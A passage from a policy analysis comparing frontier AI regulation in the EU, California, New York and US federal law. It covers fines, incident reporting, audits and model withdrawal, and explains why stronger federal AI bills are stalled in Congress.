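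State fines are too small to deter a large company by themselves. IAPP's *A view from DC* contrasted the states' caps of $1 million to $3 million with the June federal draft, which would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of revenue. Under the federal draft, a 90-day violation could have cost that developer $90 million, or 0.18 percent of revenue.

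### What the EU requires

The EU's maximum fine for the same developer, at 3 percent of turnover, would be $1.5 billion. Its rules for the most capable models are also more demanding. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of it becoming clear that the model will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce any systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

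California requires a company to follow its own safety policy, whereas the EU requires it to reduce the risk. The developer of the cyber model could publish a policy that permits releasing models that substantially help attackers. Releasing the model might then be lawful in California, but the AI Office could still demand better safeguards or order the model off the European market. The EU's idea of systemic risk is also broader than California's idea of catastrophe, since it includes serious effects on public health and fundamental rights.

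The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to report the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days and, in many cases, to have independent evaluators test their models. These evaluations are the closest the EU comes to routine outside audits, though developers can try to prove compliance in other ways.

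### Which functions are now binding?

| Function | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Documents for regulators; public summary of training data | Public safety framework and model reports | Similar to California | None |
| Incident reporting | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | None |
| Outside audit | Not routine, but the AI Office can test a model | None | None | None |
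| Approval before release | None | None | None | None |
| Withdrawal of a dangerous model | Yes | None | None | Only indirectly, through powers such as export controls |
| Control of training | None | None | None | None |

Lawmakers have chosen the functions with the most agreement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that developers write and publish. Such frameworks also require the least technical knowledge from a government. China's chatbot registry comes closer to approval before release, but it largely checks content. The September accord between the White House and six companies promises outside auditors, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding.

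### Why the stronger proposals are stuck

The most immediate obstacle to passing AI bills in Congress is a lack of time. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help the three new proposals, since most of their sponsors are Democrats.

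They would still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. An override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so dozens of Republicans would have to defy him. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he still opposed regulation. But officials in his administration have privately admitted that leaving the industry alone is untenable, according to Axios, and their actions in June and July suggest they think the government should sometimes hold back a model. Still, officials who can already get their way informally have less reason to want a law that would limit their discretion.

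Preemption makes a compromise harder. AI companies and many Republicans want a single national standard, and the Great American AI Act offered them one in return for new duties. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a similar Senate draft from September, which would have overridden state AI laws but given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The three latest proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which pleases safety and consumer groups but gives opponents less reason to accept a deal.

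Even a law that passed could fail for lack of money. If the government placed six evaluators in each of five companies and paid each of them $300,000 a year, their salaries alone would cost $9 million, nearly the whole budget reported for its testing centre. Congress decides on powers and funding separately, so a law that authorised $100 million a year would not by itself provide the money. A regulator with too few evaluators would either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones without examining them properly.
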